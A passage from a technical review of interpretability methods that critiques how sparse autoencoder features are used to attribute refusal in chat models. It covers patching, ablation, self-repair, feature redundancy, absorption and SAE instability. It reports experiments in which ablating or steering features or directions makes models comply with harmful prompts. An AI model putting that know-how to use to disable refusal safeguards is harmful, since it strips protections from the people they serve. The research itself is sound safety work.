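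The intervals for the two Gemma features are wide because there were only 148 pairs, with a contrast of 41 abstentions. Installing the unknown-name feature's values made the model abstain on 13 questions it had answered and answer 8 on which it had abstained, a net gain of 5 abstentions. The data are compatible with no effect and with the feature accounting for a third of the contrast, but they rule out the feature accounting for most of it.

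The dense direction in Gemma helps to show whether the small effect of removing the unknown-name feature is due to the concept or to the SAE feature. On the same 148 pairs, removing the direction eliminated 0.61 of the contrast, far more than removing the feature did. Gemma therefore uses information about familiarity at this token, and the single feature captures little of it. For installation, the intervals of the feature and the direction overlap too much to compare them.

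The pattern is reversed in Llama, where installing the direction has a large effect and removing it has a small one. Che and Li suggest that later components may compensate for the removed direction. The matched questions are also about different names, so they can differ in more than familiarity.

### The agreement features and the refusal direction

Grammatical agreement provides the clearest evidence that a model uses features at the values they normally take. Marks and colleagues identified 147 features in Pythia-70M that concern whether a verb should be singular or plural. Che and Li tested these features on 232 pairs with new nouns, such as "The nurse" and "The nurses". Copying the features' values along their decoder vectors transferred about 95% of the contrast in both directions, and restoring those values reversed 88% of the effect of an earlier edit.

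This shows that SAE features can score highly on the tests, but the case is much easier than refusal. The set has 147 features at six places in a very small model, and the noun is the last token of the prompt, so nearly all the information about grammatical number must be at the token where Che and Li made the edit. A single feature for danger, at one token of a long request, could score far lower and still matter for refusal.

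The results depend on how the values are written. For the last row of the table, Che and Li used the correction that makes the encoder's readings match the requested values. This reproduced the behaviour less faithfully, with installation falling from 0.95 to 0.80 and rescue from 0.88 to 0.56. Later layers do not receive the encoder's readings, so making those readings match more closely need not help.

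Both methods made the model prefer the intended verb in about 99% of pairs, but the average error in the strength of that preference was 0.60 logits with the decoder vectors and 1.48 with the matched readings. Scoring replies only as refusals or answers would not reveal a difference like this.

The refusal direction was another check that ordinary values can have an effect. Che and Li's version comes from prompts that told the model to answer or to refuse, so it concerns refusal on instruction rather than because of harm. Setting the projection at the last prompt token to its average for the "refuse" prompts raised refusal by 29 percentage points (18 to 39). Setting it at the same token to its average for the "answer" prompts lowered refusal by 6 points (2 to 11), while removing the direction everywhere lowered it by 45.

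A similar difference in scope may explain why Ferrando and colleagues' weight edit greatly reduced abstention, while removing the same feature at one token had no clear effect. The weight edit acts everywhere and also removes everything else the model writes along that decoder vector, including other features' contributions. Its effect is therefore good evidence that Gemma uses the direction, but weaker evidence that it uses the feature.

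### Tracking a concept without affecting behaviour

Several 2026 studies also find that features or directions that track a concept well can have little effect on the behaviour. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A simple classifier on the model's activations perfectly separated these questions from questions about real things. One SAE feature was active on 88% of the invented names and on none of the real ones, but amplifying this feature by up to 50 times did not change how often the model refused to answer. Adding the direction between the average activations for invented and real names made the model fabricate more.

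Galeone and colleagues also report that a detection direction and a refusal direction have a cosine similarity of only 0.12, with values from 0.12 to 0.20 across four models. This is less informative than it looks, because they built both directions from the output vectors of short, overlapping lists of words. "I" is on the promoted side of both directions and "The" is on the contrasting side of both, while "It" is on opposite sides. If the word vectors were otherwise unrelated and equally long, the overlap alone would give a cosine of about 0.11. They also found that the cosine does not predict whether a behaviour can be steered. The steering results are better evidence, though most experiments used only 20 to 55 questions per condition.

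Even the claim that a feature tracks a concept can be wrong. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, studied features that were more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. They took a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each feature and inserted them into text that contained no reasoning. This was enough to activate 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. For each remaining feature, another language model wrote texts that activated it without containing reasoning, and paraphrases of reasoning that did not activate it.

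Their standard is strict, because a feature can respond to the word "therefore" and still be useful to the model. But many refusal studies choose candidate features the same way, and harmful prompts have typical words too. A feature that separates refused from answered prompts may respond to "illegal" or "weapon" wherever the word appears. A simple test would be to insert such words into harmless sentences and see whether the feature activates.

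Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, compared how selective features are with how much they affect the model's output. GPT-2 Small had to name the person receiving something, and each feature responded to one name. Ablating a feature typically lowered the model's preference for the right name by 0.7 logits, from an average of 3.7, and with fifteen ablated at once the model was still correct on 98% of prompts. The more selective features tended to have smaller effects (a correlation of −0.56), so ranking features by selectivity alone could put those with smaller effects first.

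### Patches that work through a dormant pathway

Setting a feature to a value it normally takes can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes an illusion in which a patch changes the output as if it had replaced the relevant information, while the component that carries that information stays the same.

Their example is a network that copies its input. It takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which equals $x$. The first hidden value varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so the output depends on the input only through the third.

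Now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The hidden values are $h' = (5, 0, 5)$ for the donor and $h = (1, 0, 1)$ for the recipient, so the patched vector is

$$h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)$$

The output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if the patch had transferred the input. But the third value, which normally carries the signal, is still 1. The patch used a difference in the first value, which does not affect the output, to activate the second, which is never active on real inputs. Patching only the first value or only the second would have left the output at 1.

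Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, on the task of naming the person who receives something. They trained a direction inside one MLP to switch the model's answer to the other name. Patching along it lowered the preference for the right name by 47%, while patching all of that MLP's hidden activations raised the preference by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output, the patch's effect fell to 13.5%. MLPs are especially prone to this effect because they have more hidden dimensions than output dimensions. In this model, at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions have no effect on the output.

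The residual stream seems less exposed for two reasons. First, Makelov and colleagues found no part of it at layer 8 that all later components ignore. Second, everything earlier layers have computed for the last token position passes through the residual stream vector there, so no earlier component can write to the direction and bypass the patch. Patching along a direction the researchers trained at this location lowered the preference by 141%, enough to reverse it on average, while patching the whole vector lowered it by 124%. After they removed the part of the direction that the most important later attention heads ignore, the effect was still 128%.

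These arguments do not fully apply to a feature patch. The residual stream at an earlier prompt token is only one of several routes to the reply, because later positions also attend to other tokens. A feature's encoder and decoder vectors also differ. If the two prompts' activations differ along the encoder vector but hardly differ along the decoder vector, the patch uses the first difference to create a new one along the decoder vector, much as in the toy network.

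Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found that copying only the part of a residual stream vector along a learned direction often changes the output more than copying the whole vector, even where copying the whole vector has no significant effect. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. In a small Qwen model that classified movie reviews, the part along one learned direction moved the answer three times as far as the whole vector did, so the rest of the vector must have moved it about twice as far as the whole vector did, in the opposite direction.

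They attribute most of the excess to training that rewards a direction for having a larger effect. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed the training target to match the effect of the whole vector. They also note that other researchers dispute Makelov and colleagues' interpretation of the GPT-2 result as a dormant pathway.

SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than a large effect on the output, so decoder vectors should be less prone to this excess. But choosing the strongest of several thousand features for refusal partly reintroduces the problem. The effect of copying the whole vector at the same token, as Che and Li did with the two names for a game, is a good reference for comparison. If one feature has a larger effect than the whole vector, something else in the vector normally counteracts it.

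### Steered states that no prompt produces

A feature's value can be within its natural range even when no text would produce the activation as a whole. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that a prompt can almost never produce a steered activation. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the states they produce are separate points in a continuous space. Adding a steering vector to one of these points lands exactly on another with probability zero. The proof covers random vectors and vectors made by subtracting averages, like the refusal direction. Even if someone designs a vector to reach another prompt's state at one token, the two runs almost surely diverge at the next.

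Mishra and colleagues also tried to find matching prompts for three small chat models. Their search algorithm checks every token in the vocabulary at each position. It recovered the original prompt from unedited activations but failed at the first token for every steered prompt they tried. The closest match was usually the prompt they had started from.

So a behaviour produced by steering may be one that no prompt can produce through the same internal states. But the theorem can't be used to tell good edits from bad ones, because it holds for a vector of any length. Even a tiny step that has no effect lands on a state that no prompt produces, and by the same reasoning so would a patch to a natural value. The distance between the edited state and natural ones is probably what matters for attribution, and Mishra and colleagues leave that question for later work. Keeping a feature within its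 natural range limits this distance along only one direction.

### Which claims the refusal studies have tested

Most studies of refusal features have tested association or control. Joad and colleagues chose features by their difference in activation frequency, which is evidence of association, using a score adapted from Ferrando and colleagues. They then steered with averaged decoder vectors and showed that the features had control as a group. The clamping experiments on Phi-3 Mini also showed control, at values chosen for their effect. Lindsey and colleagues showed control with a bomb-making feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but needed ten times the feature's ordinary level.

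*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* also tests control, although the strengths it uses may look natural. A feature's recorded maximum comes from a large sample of text and may occur on a single word in one passage, while on a request about payment the feature may normally be completely inactive. The edit also covered every token of the prompt, but a feature for scams would be active on only a few tokens of real text.

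Suppose the scam feature reaches 40 on a newspaper report about fraud, 0 on the harmless payment request, and 6 on a similar request from someone who openly intends to cheat a client. Adding 40 at every token shows that the feature can cause a refusal. A test of sufficiency would instead copy the 6 to the corresponding token of the harmless request, which would show how much of the difference between the two replies the feature normally explains. None of the refusal studies discussed so far has reported this test for an individual SAE feature.

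Prakash and colleagues provide further, indirect evidence about use. They searched for sets of features whose ablation turns a refusal into compliance. Finding such a set suggests that the model depends on something in it, but does not show how much each feature contributes. The ablation also sets features to zero rather than to the values they have on a matched prompt that the model answers.

Yeo and colleagues multiplied activations by a negative number, which gives values that the SAE's encoder never outputs, so their main results concern control. Their two experiments on Llama's harm features together suggest that the edit acted through the refusal features, which is close to a rescue test. However, the experiments do not give a rescue fraction, because they measured different outcomes and the edit was outside the natural range.

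Installation and removal can also give conflicting results for harmful requests. In early experiments on attention heads, rather than SAE features, in Llama-2-7b-chat, the researchers found a set of heads that could induce refusal. Arditi reported that when they replaced these heads' outputs on a harmful prompt with those from a harmless one, the model still refused strongly. Ablating the heads did not stop the refusal either. Arditi took this to mean that the heads were sufficient for refusal but not necessary, and that other pathways could also trigger it.

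## When several features can do the same job

If either of two components is enough to make a model refuse, disabling only one of them won't stop the refusal. This may be why Llama-2-7b-chat kept refusing after researchers disabled attention heads that could induce refusal. Patching a single SAE feature can miss that feature's role in refusal for the same reason.

Suppose a request activates feature A, for weapons, and feature B, for threats against a person. The table shows the model's response to each combination of A and B under two assumptions, which Heimersheim and Nanda compare to the OR and AND gates of a digital circuit.

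| A | B | If either is enough (OR) | If both are needed (AND) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | Refuses | Refuses |
| Off | On | Refuses | Answers |
| On | Off | Refuses | Answers |
| Off | Off | Answers | Answers |

If either feature is enough to cause a refusal, the result depends on whether the experimenter removes or restores features. An experimenter who removes them starts in the top row, and the model still refuses when only A or only B is removed, so both look irrelevant. An experimenter who restores them starts in the bottom row, and either feature alone brings the refusal back. If the model needs both features, as in the earlier example of a weapon and a request for instructions, removing either one stops the refusal, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

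The effects of single removals also fail to add up. Count a change from refusing to answering as 1. Removing both features has an effect of 1 in either case, but the two single removals sum to 0 in the OR case and to 2 in the AND case. Crediting each feature with the whole effect in the AND case counts one refusal twice. If $E_A$, $E_B$ and $E_{AB}$ are the effects of removing A, B and both, the mismatch is

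$$I = E_{AB} - (E_A + E_B)$$

This interaction is $1$ for OR, $-1$ for AND, and $0$ if the two contributions simply add.

Gradient-based scores don't solve the problem. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) gives a formula for an OR gate, $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x - y)$, which equals 1 if either input is 1. When both inputs are 1, the gradient is zero, so both features get a score of zero. Integrated gradients, with both inputs moved to zero together, give each feature a score of one half. They give the same scores for the AND gate $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$, so the scores add up correctly but can't be used to tell the two gates apart.

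A yes-or-no measure of refusal can also make additive features look like an OR gate or an AND gate. Suppose the model refuses when a score is above 0, and each of two features adds 4. If the score starts at $-3$, either feature alone is enough to cause a refusal. If it starts at $-6$, one feature raises it only to $-2$, so the model needs both. The same pair could therefore look redundant on a blatant request and jointly necessary on a borderline one, although removing one feature always lowers the score by 4. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, expects most overlapping causes in neural networks to be additive like this, so a continuous measure would detect each one.

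Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, found all three patterns among the connections between components of GPT-2 Small. They searched once by removal and once by restoration, then classed connections found only by removal as AND, only by restoration as OR, and by both as additive. On the task of naming the person who receives something, OR connections almost always came from components with the same function, while AND connections typically came from components with different functions. If one search keeps many more connections than the other, some additive connections end up in the wrong class.

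### Self-repair

Two causes can act at the same time, or one can act only if the other fails. In Mueller's example, two children throw rocks at a bottle. If both rocks hit it together, each was enough to break it. If one arrives first, the other would have broken the bottle only if the first had missed. A model may likewise have a backup feature that stays off until an edit removes the main one. In both cases, removing either feature alone has no effect, but simultaneous causes are both active on the unedited prompt, while a backup becomes active only after the edit.

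Researchers first saw such backups in GPT-2 Small. When they disabled the attention heads that copy a name to the output, other heads began copying it. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of this recovery to two heads that normally lower the name's score. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues removed single layers of a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts. After they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, and late MLP layers suppressed it less. In the middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score. The paper left open whether features behave the same way.

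Some of this recovery requires no backup component. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed individual heads in several families of models and found that later components generally compensated only partly, though the amount varied widely and sometimes exceeded the original loss. They traced perhaps 30% of the recovery to the final normalization step, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head tends to shrink the residual stream, so the division amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models had mechanisms whose function was self-repair, but came to suspect that many cases are side effects of putting the model in a state that no input produces.

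### Dormant refusal features

Prakash and colleagues (AAAI 2026) report apparent self-repair among refusal features. For each of 861 harmful prompts, they looked for a set of features that made the model comply when ablated together. Many features in these sets were inactive on the prompts for which they mattered.

| Measurement | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct features across all sets | 2,538 | 110 |
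| Of these, inactive before the edit | 1,656 | 77 |
| Prompts answered after ablating the full sets | about 280 | about 600 |
| Prompts answered when the inactive features were left alone | 103 | 372 |
| Prompts answered after ablating random active features | 5 | 0 |

An inactive feature can matter here only if it becomes active when the others are ablated, and the fourth row suggests that this happened on many prompts. Prakash and colleagues conclude that inactive features become active to compensate for the ablated ones. Their data are much stronger evidence that these features become active than that they compensate, since a feature can become active after an edit without doing the missing feature's job.

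One step in their analysis raises a further doubt about whether the features were dormant. They describe keeping a prompt only if ablating the inactive features alone affected the outcome. Ablating a feature should have no effect on tokens where it is inactive, so any effect would have to come from tokens that the inactivity check left out or that the model generated later. The description may be imprecise, but as written, the criterion selects prompts for which the features were active somewhere.

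The random control is better than most because it used active features and the same number of them as the selected sets. It shows that the selected sets have a special connection to refusal, but it does not control for the damage that ablating them causes. In Llama, ablating the selected sets raised the loss on ordinary text from 2.46 to 3.35, while removing the refusal direction left it at 2.46. Gemma's loss rose only from 3.40 to 3.55. Ablating the sets evidently pushed Llama far from its normal state, which is when side effects of the kind Rushing and Nanda describe are most likely.

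### Compensation or an artefact

After the ablation in Llama, 74% of the dormant features became active, but about 97% of those did so on the start-of-text token, which precedes every prompt. This is the best reason to doubt that they compensate for the ablated features.

The start-of-text token comes first and attention cannot draw on later positions, so its activations are identical for every prompt, harmful or harmless. A feature that switches on there cannot be responding to the request or to edits at later tokens, so the ablation must have altered the start-of-text token itself.

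The first token is unusually sensitive to changes. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that a single direction accounts for 97% of the variance in Llama-3.1-8B's middle-layer activations, but only 3% when the first position is excluded. Attention heads also tend to attend heavily to tokens with such extreme values, so a change there can affect the whole reply. In several other models, Delisle and Tan found that the features that reconstruct this direction also have components in other directions, which normally cancel out. Ablating one such feature leaves the remaining components uncancelled, which accounted for 88% to 100% of the damage.

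They trained their own SAEs, so these results may not carry over to the ones Prakash and colleagues used, which have a different problem. *Llama Scope* (2024), which introduced the SAEs for Llama, and *Gemma Scope* (2024), which introduced those for Gemma, both excluded the start-of-text token from training. On that token, the encoder extrapolates from ordinary tokens to a very different vector, so a feature that appears to activate there may do so for reasons unrelated to its label.

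The case for compensation is stronger in Gemma, where the reactivated features were spread over many tokens and the start-of-text token accounted for only 16% of the activity. Prakash and colleagues also set these features to positive values on that token during harmless requests. At low values, Gemma called meditation "a serious and potentially harmful practice", and at higher values it refused to discuss it. The same edit made Llama produce broken text with scattered instances of "no". In Gemma, then, these features can promote refusal from the start-of-text token. However, the experiment only tested control at values the experimenters chose, and some of Gemma's replies at high values were also incoherent. Setting random features to similar values on the same token would show how much of the effect is specific to the dormant features.

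Repeating the ablation without editing the start-of-text token, which carries no information about the request, would do much to distinguish the two explanations. If the dormant features then stay off and no longer affect the outcome, their apparent role was an artefact of editing that token. If they switch on at the words of the request or at the template tokens after it, and leaving them alone still restores the refusal, they are much more likely to be backups.

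Copying feature values from a matched prompt that the model answers, instead of setting them to zero, would automatically leave the start-of-text token unchanged. Both prompts have the same values at that token, so the patch adds nothing there.

Ablating unrelated features that disturb the model by the same amount is a useful control for the reactivations at other tokens. Backups for refusal should activate when refusal features are ablated and mostly stay inactive after the unrelated ablation. Holding the normalization factor fixed, as Rushing and Nanda suggest, would remove another source of apparent repair.

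### Interactions between features

Prakash and colleagues also used a classifier with a term for every pair of features to look for interactions. The features found this way affected refusal on far more prompts than those found with a linear probe, which gives each feature one weight and adds up the weighted features. The probe's features led Llama to comply on only 101 prompts. They take this as evidence that refusal features interact in a non-linear way.

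The comparison is somewhat unfair to the probe because the pairwise classifier's features were ranked by their similarity to features already known to affect refusal, while the probe's were ranked only by the size of their weights. This difference in ranking could explain part of the gap. Both classifiers also learned to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts, so a pairwise term may reflect two topics that often occur together in harmful requests, even if the model never combines them.

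A probe can also miss a feature for the simpler reason that the feature is inactive at the token the probe reads. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) reports that in GPT-2 and two Gemma models, the probe implied little or no change for 29% to 37% of the single-feature ablations that had a non-negligible effect. In almost all of these cases, the feature was never active at the final token, the only one the probe read. This is unlikely to explain the result for Llama, where the share was only 4% and both of Prakash and colleagues' classifiers used activations from the same tokens.

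Direct edits give better evidence of how the features depend on one another. In Llama, ablating only the features that the pairwise classifier added made the model comply on 330 of 372 prompts. It also switched off an average of 12% of the active features in the original sets and lowered the activity of the rest by 81%. The added features thus seem to work largely through the original ones, so crediting both groups with a full effect would count much of it twice. In Gemma, ablating only the added features made the model comply on just 8 prompts, while ablating the original sets switched off all of the added features, so there the added features depend mostly on the original ones.

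### What a joint test should report

A joint test of two features, A and B, takes four runs, with refusal measured on a continuous scale: neither feature removed, only A removed, only B removed, and both removed. Reporting all four results shows the single effects, the joint effect, and the interaction, which is the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects. If removing either feature alone lowers the log-odds of refusal by 0.5 and removing both lowers them by 6, the interaction is 5. A ranking of single features would not show this interaction, even though it accounts for most of the joint effect.

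Larger sets have too many combinations to test, with more than $10^{33}$ for the 110 features in Llama. A practical minimum is to remove each feature alone, then remove the whole set and restore each feature alone. This takes 222 runs per prompt, including the unedited run and the run with the whole set removed. It still misses some arrangements. For example, if a refusal requires either A and B together or C and D together, removing or restoring any one of the four alone has no effect. Researchers therefore also need to test some groups, chosen at random or because their members tend to be active together.

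Researchers should compare the selected set of features with control sets matched on more than size. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) uses random sets with a similar activation frequency and average strength. On one task that requires learning from examples in the prompt, ablating nine selected features lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating the matched sets left it at 93.6% on average. For refusal, researchers should also report the loss on ordinary text after ablating each kind of set.

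A joint test should also list which features were active before the edit, which became active after it, and on which tokens. Mueller recommends activating features that are off as well as ablating those that are on, since this can reveal a backup without first finding the feature it replaces. The activation values should come from prompts that naturally activate the feature. Redundancy is also a reason to report removal and rescue side by side, each with an interval, as Che and Li do.

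## How the choice of sparse autoencoder changes the result

This method can attribute a refusal only to features in the SAE's dictionary, its full set of decoder vectors. Two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model can have different dictionaries, so the same refusal may be attributed to different features. Testing features jointly doesn't solve this problem if they all come from one SAE.

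### Training data

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained two SAEs on the middle-layer residual stream of a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. They used text from the Pile for one and from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of chatbot conversations, for the other. Each SAE had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens. On chat data, the chat SAE explained 81% of the variance in the activations, compared with 75% for the Pile SAE.

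The gap was much larger for refusal. The team computed a refusal direction from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and tried to rebuild it from a few features. They needed more than 32 features from the Pile SAE to rebuild it better than a single feature from the chat SAE did.

The most relevant features also had different meanings. In the chat SAE, the feature with the largest activation difference activated on the template tokens after a harmful request, just before the model refuses. In the Pile SAE, the top feature by the same measure often activated at the end of the assistant's replies and had no obvious connection to refusal. The Pile feature closest to the refusal direction activated on harmful words such as "bomb". Researchers could therefore attribute the same refusals to a feature for refusing or a feature for harm, depending on which SAE they used.

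Kissane and colleagues suggest that this happens because an SAE has a limited number of features and training assigns few of them to rare concepts. Harmful text is fairly common on the web, but harmful instructions are much rarer, so a separate feature for them does little to reduce the average error.

Two more SAEs, trained on the base model, helped separate the effect of the training text from the effect of the model. The base-model SAE trained on conversations reconstructed the refusal direction better than the chat-model SAE trained on the Pile, so the text mattered more. This affects which public SAEs are suitable. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* trains its SAEs on activations from Qwen3 chat models, but uses educational web pages rather than conversations as the text.

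Each combination of text and model had only one SAE, so part of the difference could come from the random seed. But Yeo and colleagues found a similar effect in Gemma-2-2B. They trained the base-model SAEs for five middle layers further on LMSYS-Chat-1M, which raised the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and its reconstruction from 0.86 to 0.98.

This improvement is larger than they suggest when they call it slight. With a cosine of 0.86, even the best rescaling of the rebuilt direction misses $1 - 0.86^2 \approx 26\%$ of the squared length of the original, compared with about 4% at 0.98. The usual quality check would not have revealed the problem, because replacing the activations on harmful prompts with either SAE's output left the model's loss within 0.3 of its original 5.65.

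### Random seed

SAE training starts from random weights, and the loss has many local minima, so two runs on the same data can end with different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. They paired the SAEs' features one to one to maximize the average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if pairing by encoder vectors and pairing by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7.

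Only 42% of the features were shared between training runs, and only 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's features appeared in none of the other eight. Overlap fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. It was also higher for ReLU SAEs than for TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the highest activations.

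A feature that appears in only one run can still have a convincing label. One such feature was labelled as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with a detection score of 0.865. The feature paired with it in the other run was for characters inside longer words.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compares 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, trained on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other runs. This result is more favourable than Paulo and Belrose's, but the dictionaries were smaller and a match required only similar decoder vectors. About 52% of features were stable (recurring in at least 95% of the other runs), and 10% were unstable (recurring in at most 5%). Even after ten billion tokens of training, about 8% were unstable.

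They also compared how much stable and unstable features matter to the model. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable features still did much more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. This is reassuring for features with large general effects, but less so for a feature specific to refusal, which would hardly affect predictions on ordinary text.

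The decoder vectors of the unstable features differ between runs but occupy a similar lower-dimensional region each time, so these features are not simply noise. One explanation is that many sets of directions describe such a region about equally well, and the seed determines which set the SAE learns. A simulation with 100 known features reproduced this pattern. The 20 features that lay in a shared plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, while the rest reappeared in almost every run. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real model.

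As a made-up example of the effect on attribution, suppose the part of an activation that lies in such a plane is $(3, 4)$, and refusal depends only on the first coordinate, increasing with slope 1. Dictionaries A and B both reconstruct this part perfectly. Each feature's attribution is the estimated drop in refusal from zeroing it.

| Feature | Decoder vector | Value | Slope | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
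| A1 | $(1, 0)$ | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| A2 | $(0, 1)$ | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 | $(0.8, 0.6)$ | 4.8 | 0.8 | 3.84 |
| B2 | $(-0.6, 0.8)$ | 1.4 | −0.6 | −0.84 |

A2 has no effect on refusal, while B2 reduces it. Yet their decoder vectors have a cosine of 0.8, so the two would count as the same feature under Gerasimov and colleagues' rule. The scores add up to 3 in both dictionaries, so the sum over a group of related features can be more reliable than the individual scores.

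Two runs can also disagree about which features are active, even with the same dictionary. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that for some dictionaries, two equally accurate encoders can activate different features on the same input. This affects attribution because the score depends on each feature's activation as well as its slope.

In two runs of TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, with 40 features active at a time, matched decoder vectors had an average cosine of 0.81, but the overlap between the sets of active features was only 0.40 (features active in both runs divided by features active in either). About 23 of the 40 active features therefore had an active counterpart in the other run. Allowing negative activations raised the overlap to 0.63, or about 31 of 40, but slightly increased the reconstruction error. A more flexible encoder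 made the SAEs almost perfectly consistent on simulated data, but not on real activations.

### Dictionary size

A larger dictionary has room for narrower features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into features for commas, periods and question marks, with none left for punctuation in general.

When a larger dictionary splits a feature into several, a real cause of refusal can fall in the ranking. Suppose a feature for harmful requests raises refusal by 3 on every prompt in a set. In a larger dictionary, separate features for fraud, weapons and drugs might each raise it by 3 on only a third of the prompts. Each then averages 1, so a less important feature that averages 1.5 would rank above all three.

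In feature absorption, a general feature remains in the dictionary but does not activate on some inputs where its concept is present, because a narrower feature represents that concept instead. *A is for Absorption* (2024) demonstrates this in simulated data where one concept occurs only together with a more general one. The SAE's general feature was active only when the narrower concept was absent, and the narrower feature's decoder vector was the sum of both concepts' directions. This arrangement lowers the SAE's loss because it represents both concepts with one active feature instead of two.

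*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, describes a feature for words starting with S that might be active on 95% of them and miss the rest for no apparent reason. It measures absorption by finding words on which the main feature for a letter fails and other features compensate.

The same thing could happen to a "harmful request" feature. Suppose the model represents harmful requests along $h$ and weapons along $w$, two perpendicular directions of length 1, and every request about weapons in the SAE's training data is also harmful. On such a request, the activation is $h + w$. Suppose also that only $h$ affects refusal, with slope 4.

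| Dictionary | Feature | Decoder vector | Value | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without absorption | Harmful request | $h$ | 1 | 4 |
| Without absorption | Weapons | $w$ | 1 | 0 |
| With absorption | Harmful request | $h$ | 0 | 0 |
| With absorption | Weapons | $(h+w)/\sqrt{2}$ | 1.41 | 4 |

With absorption, patching attributes the refusal of a weapons request entirely to the weapons feature, although the model refuses because of harm in general. On a request about fraud, where no narrower feature has absorbed the "harmful request" feature, that feature is active and patching attributes the refusal to it. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the model refuses the two requests for different reasons.

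The projection of the activation onto the silent feature's decoder vector is still 1, so projecting out that direction lowers refusal even though zeroing the feature does nothing. The cosine similarity between the two decoder vectors, 0.71 in this example, is another warning sign.

Absorption could also affect the overlap rule that Yeo and colleagues used to separate refusal features from harm features. If a general refusal feature is inactive in just one of the seven categories, the rule classifies it as a harm feature.

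There is some evidence that size affects real SAEs in this way. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* compares dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features in Qwen3-1.7B. On the outputs of attention layers, the larger dictionaries preserved the model's performance less reliably at the same sparsity. The paper suggests splitting and absorption as possible causes but doesn't test for them.

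### Comparison with random dictionaries

If an SAE's features correspond to something in the model, they should do better than features built from random directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested this, mainly on Gemma-2-2B, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They trained some SAEs with decoder vectors frozen at random values, some with encoder vectors frozen at random values, and some whose decoder vectors had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

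The SAEs with restricted decoder vectors nearly matched ordinary ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on how well labels predict activations, 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The goal in causal editing is to change one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without changing other facts.

Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests rather than of SAEs in general. The restricted SAEs are also less random than they sound. A cosine of 0.8 leaves up to 36% of a vector's squared length to be learned, whereas two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. SAEs with completely random decoder vectors had editing scores of 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary SAEs, so learned directions help, though random ones do surprisingly well.

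One reason may be that the editing test searches 73,728 directions for the best features to edit, so it can find a useful combination even when the directions are random. A search for refusal features has the same advantage, so running it on a random dictionary would be a good control.

The cosine similarity expected by chance can be estimated without training anything. The closest of 73,728 random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.09 with the refusal direction, well below the average of 0.23 for Yeo and colleagues' refusal features. However, real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and random vectors with the same uneven spread could come closer to the refusal direction.

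Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on simulated activations, which they generated from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. TopK SAEs recovered 43% of these features and the other three types recovered only 7% to 9%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent, which supports Kissane and colleagues' explanation for the missing refusal features.

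Checking whether features recur across seeds may be better than relying on label scores. Labels can score well even when the model's weights are random, but few features recurred across seeds when Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights.

### The part the SAE does not rebuild

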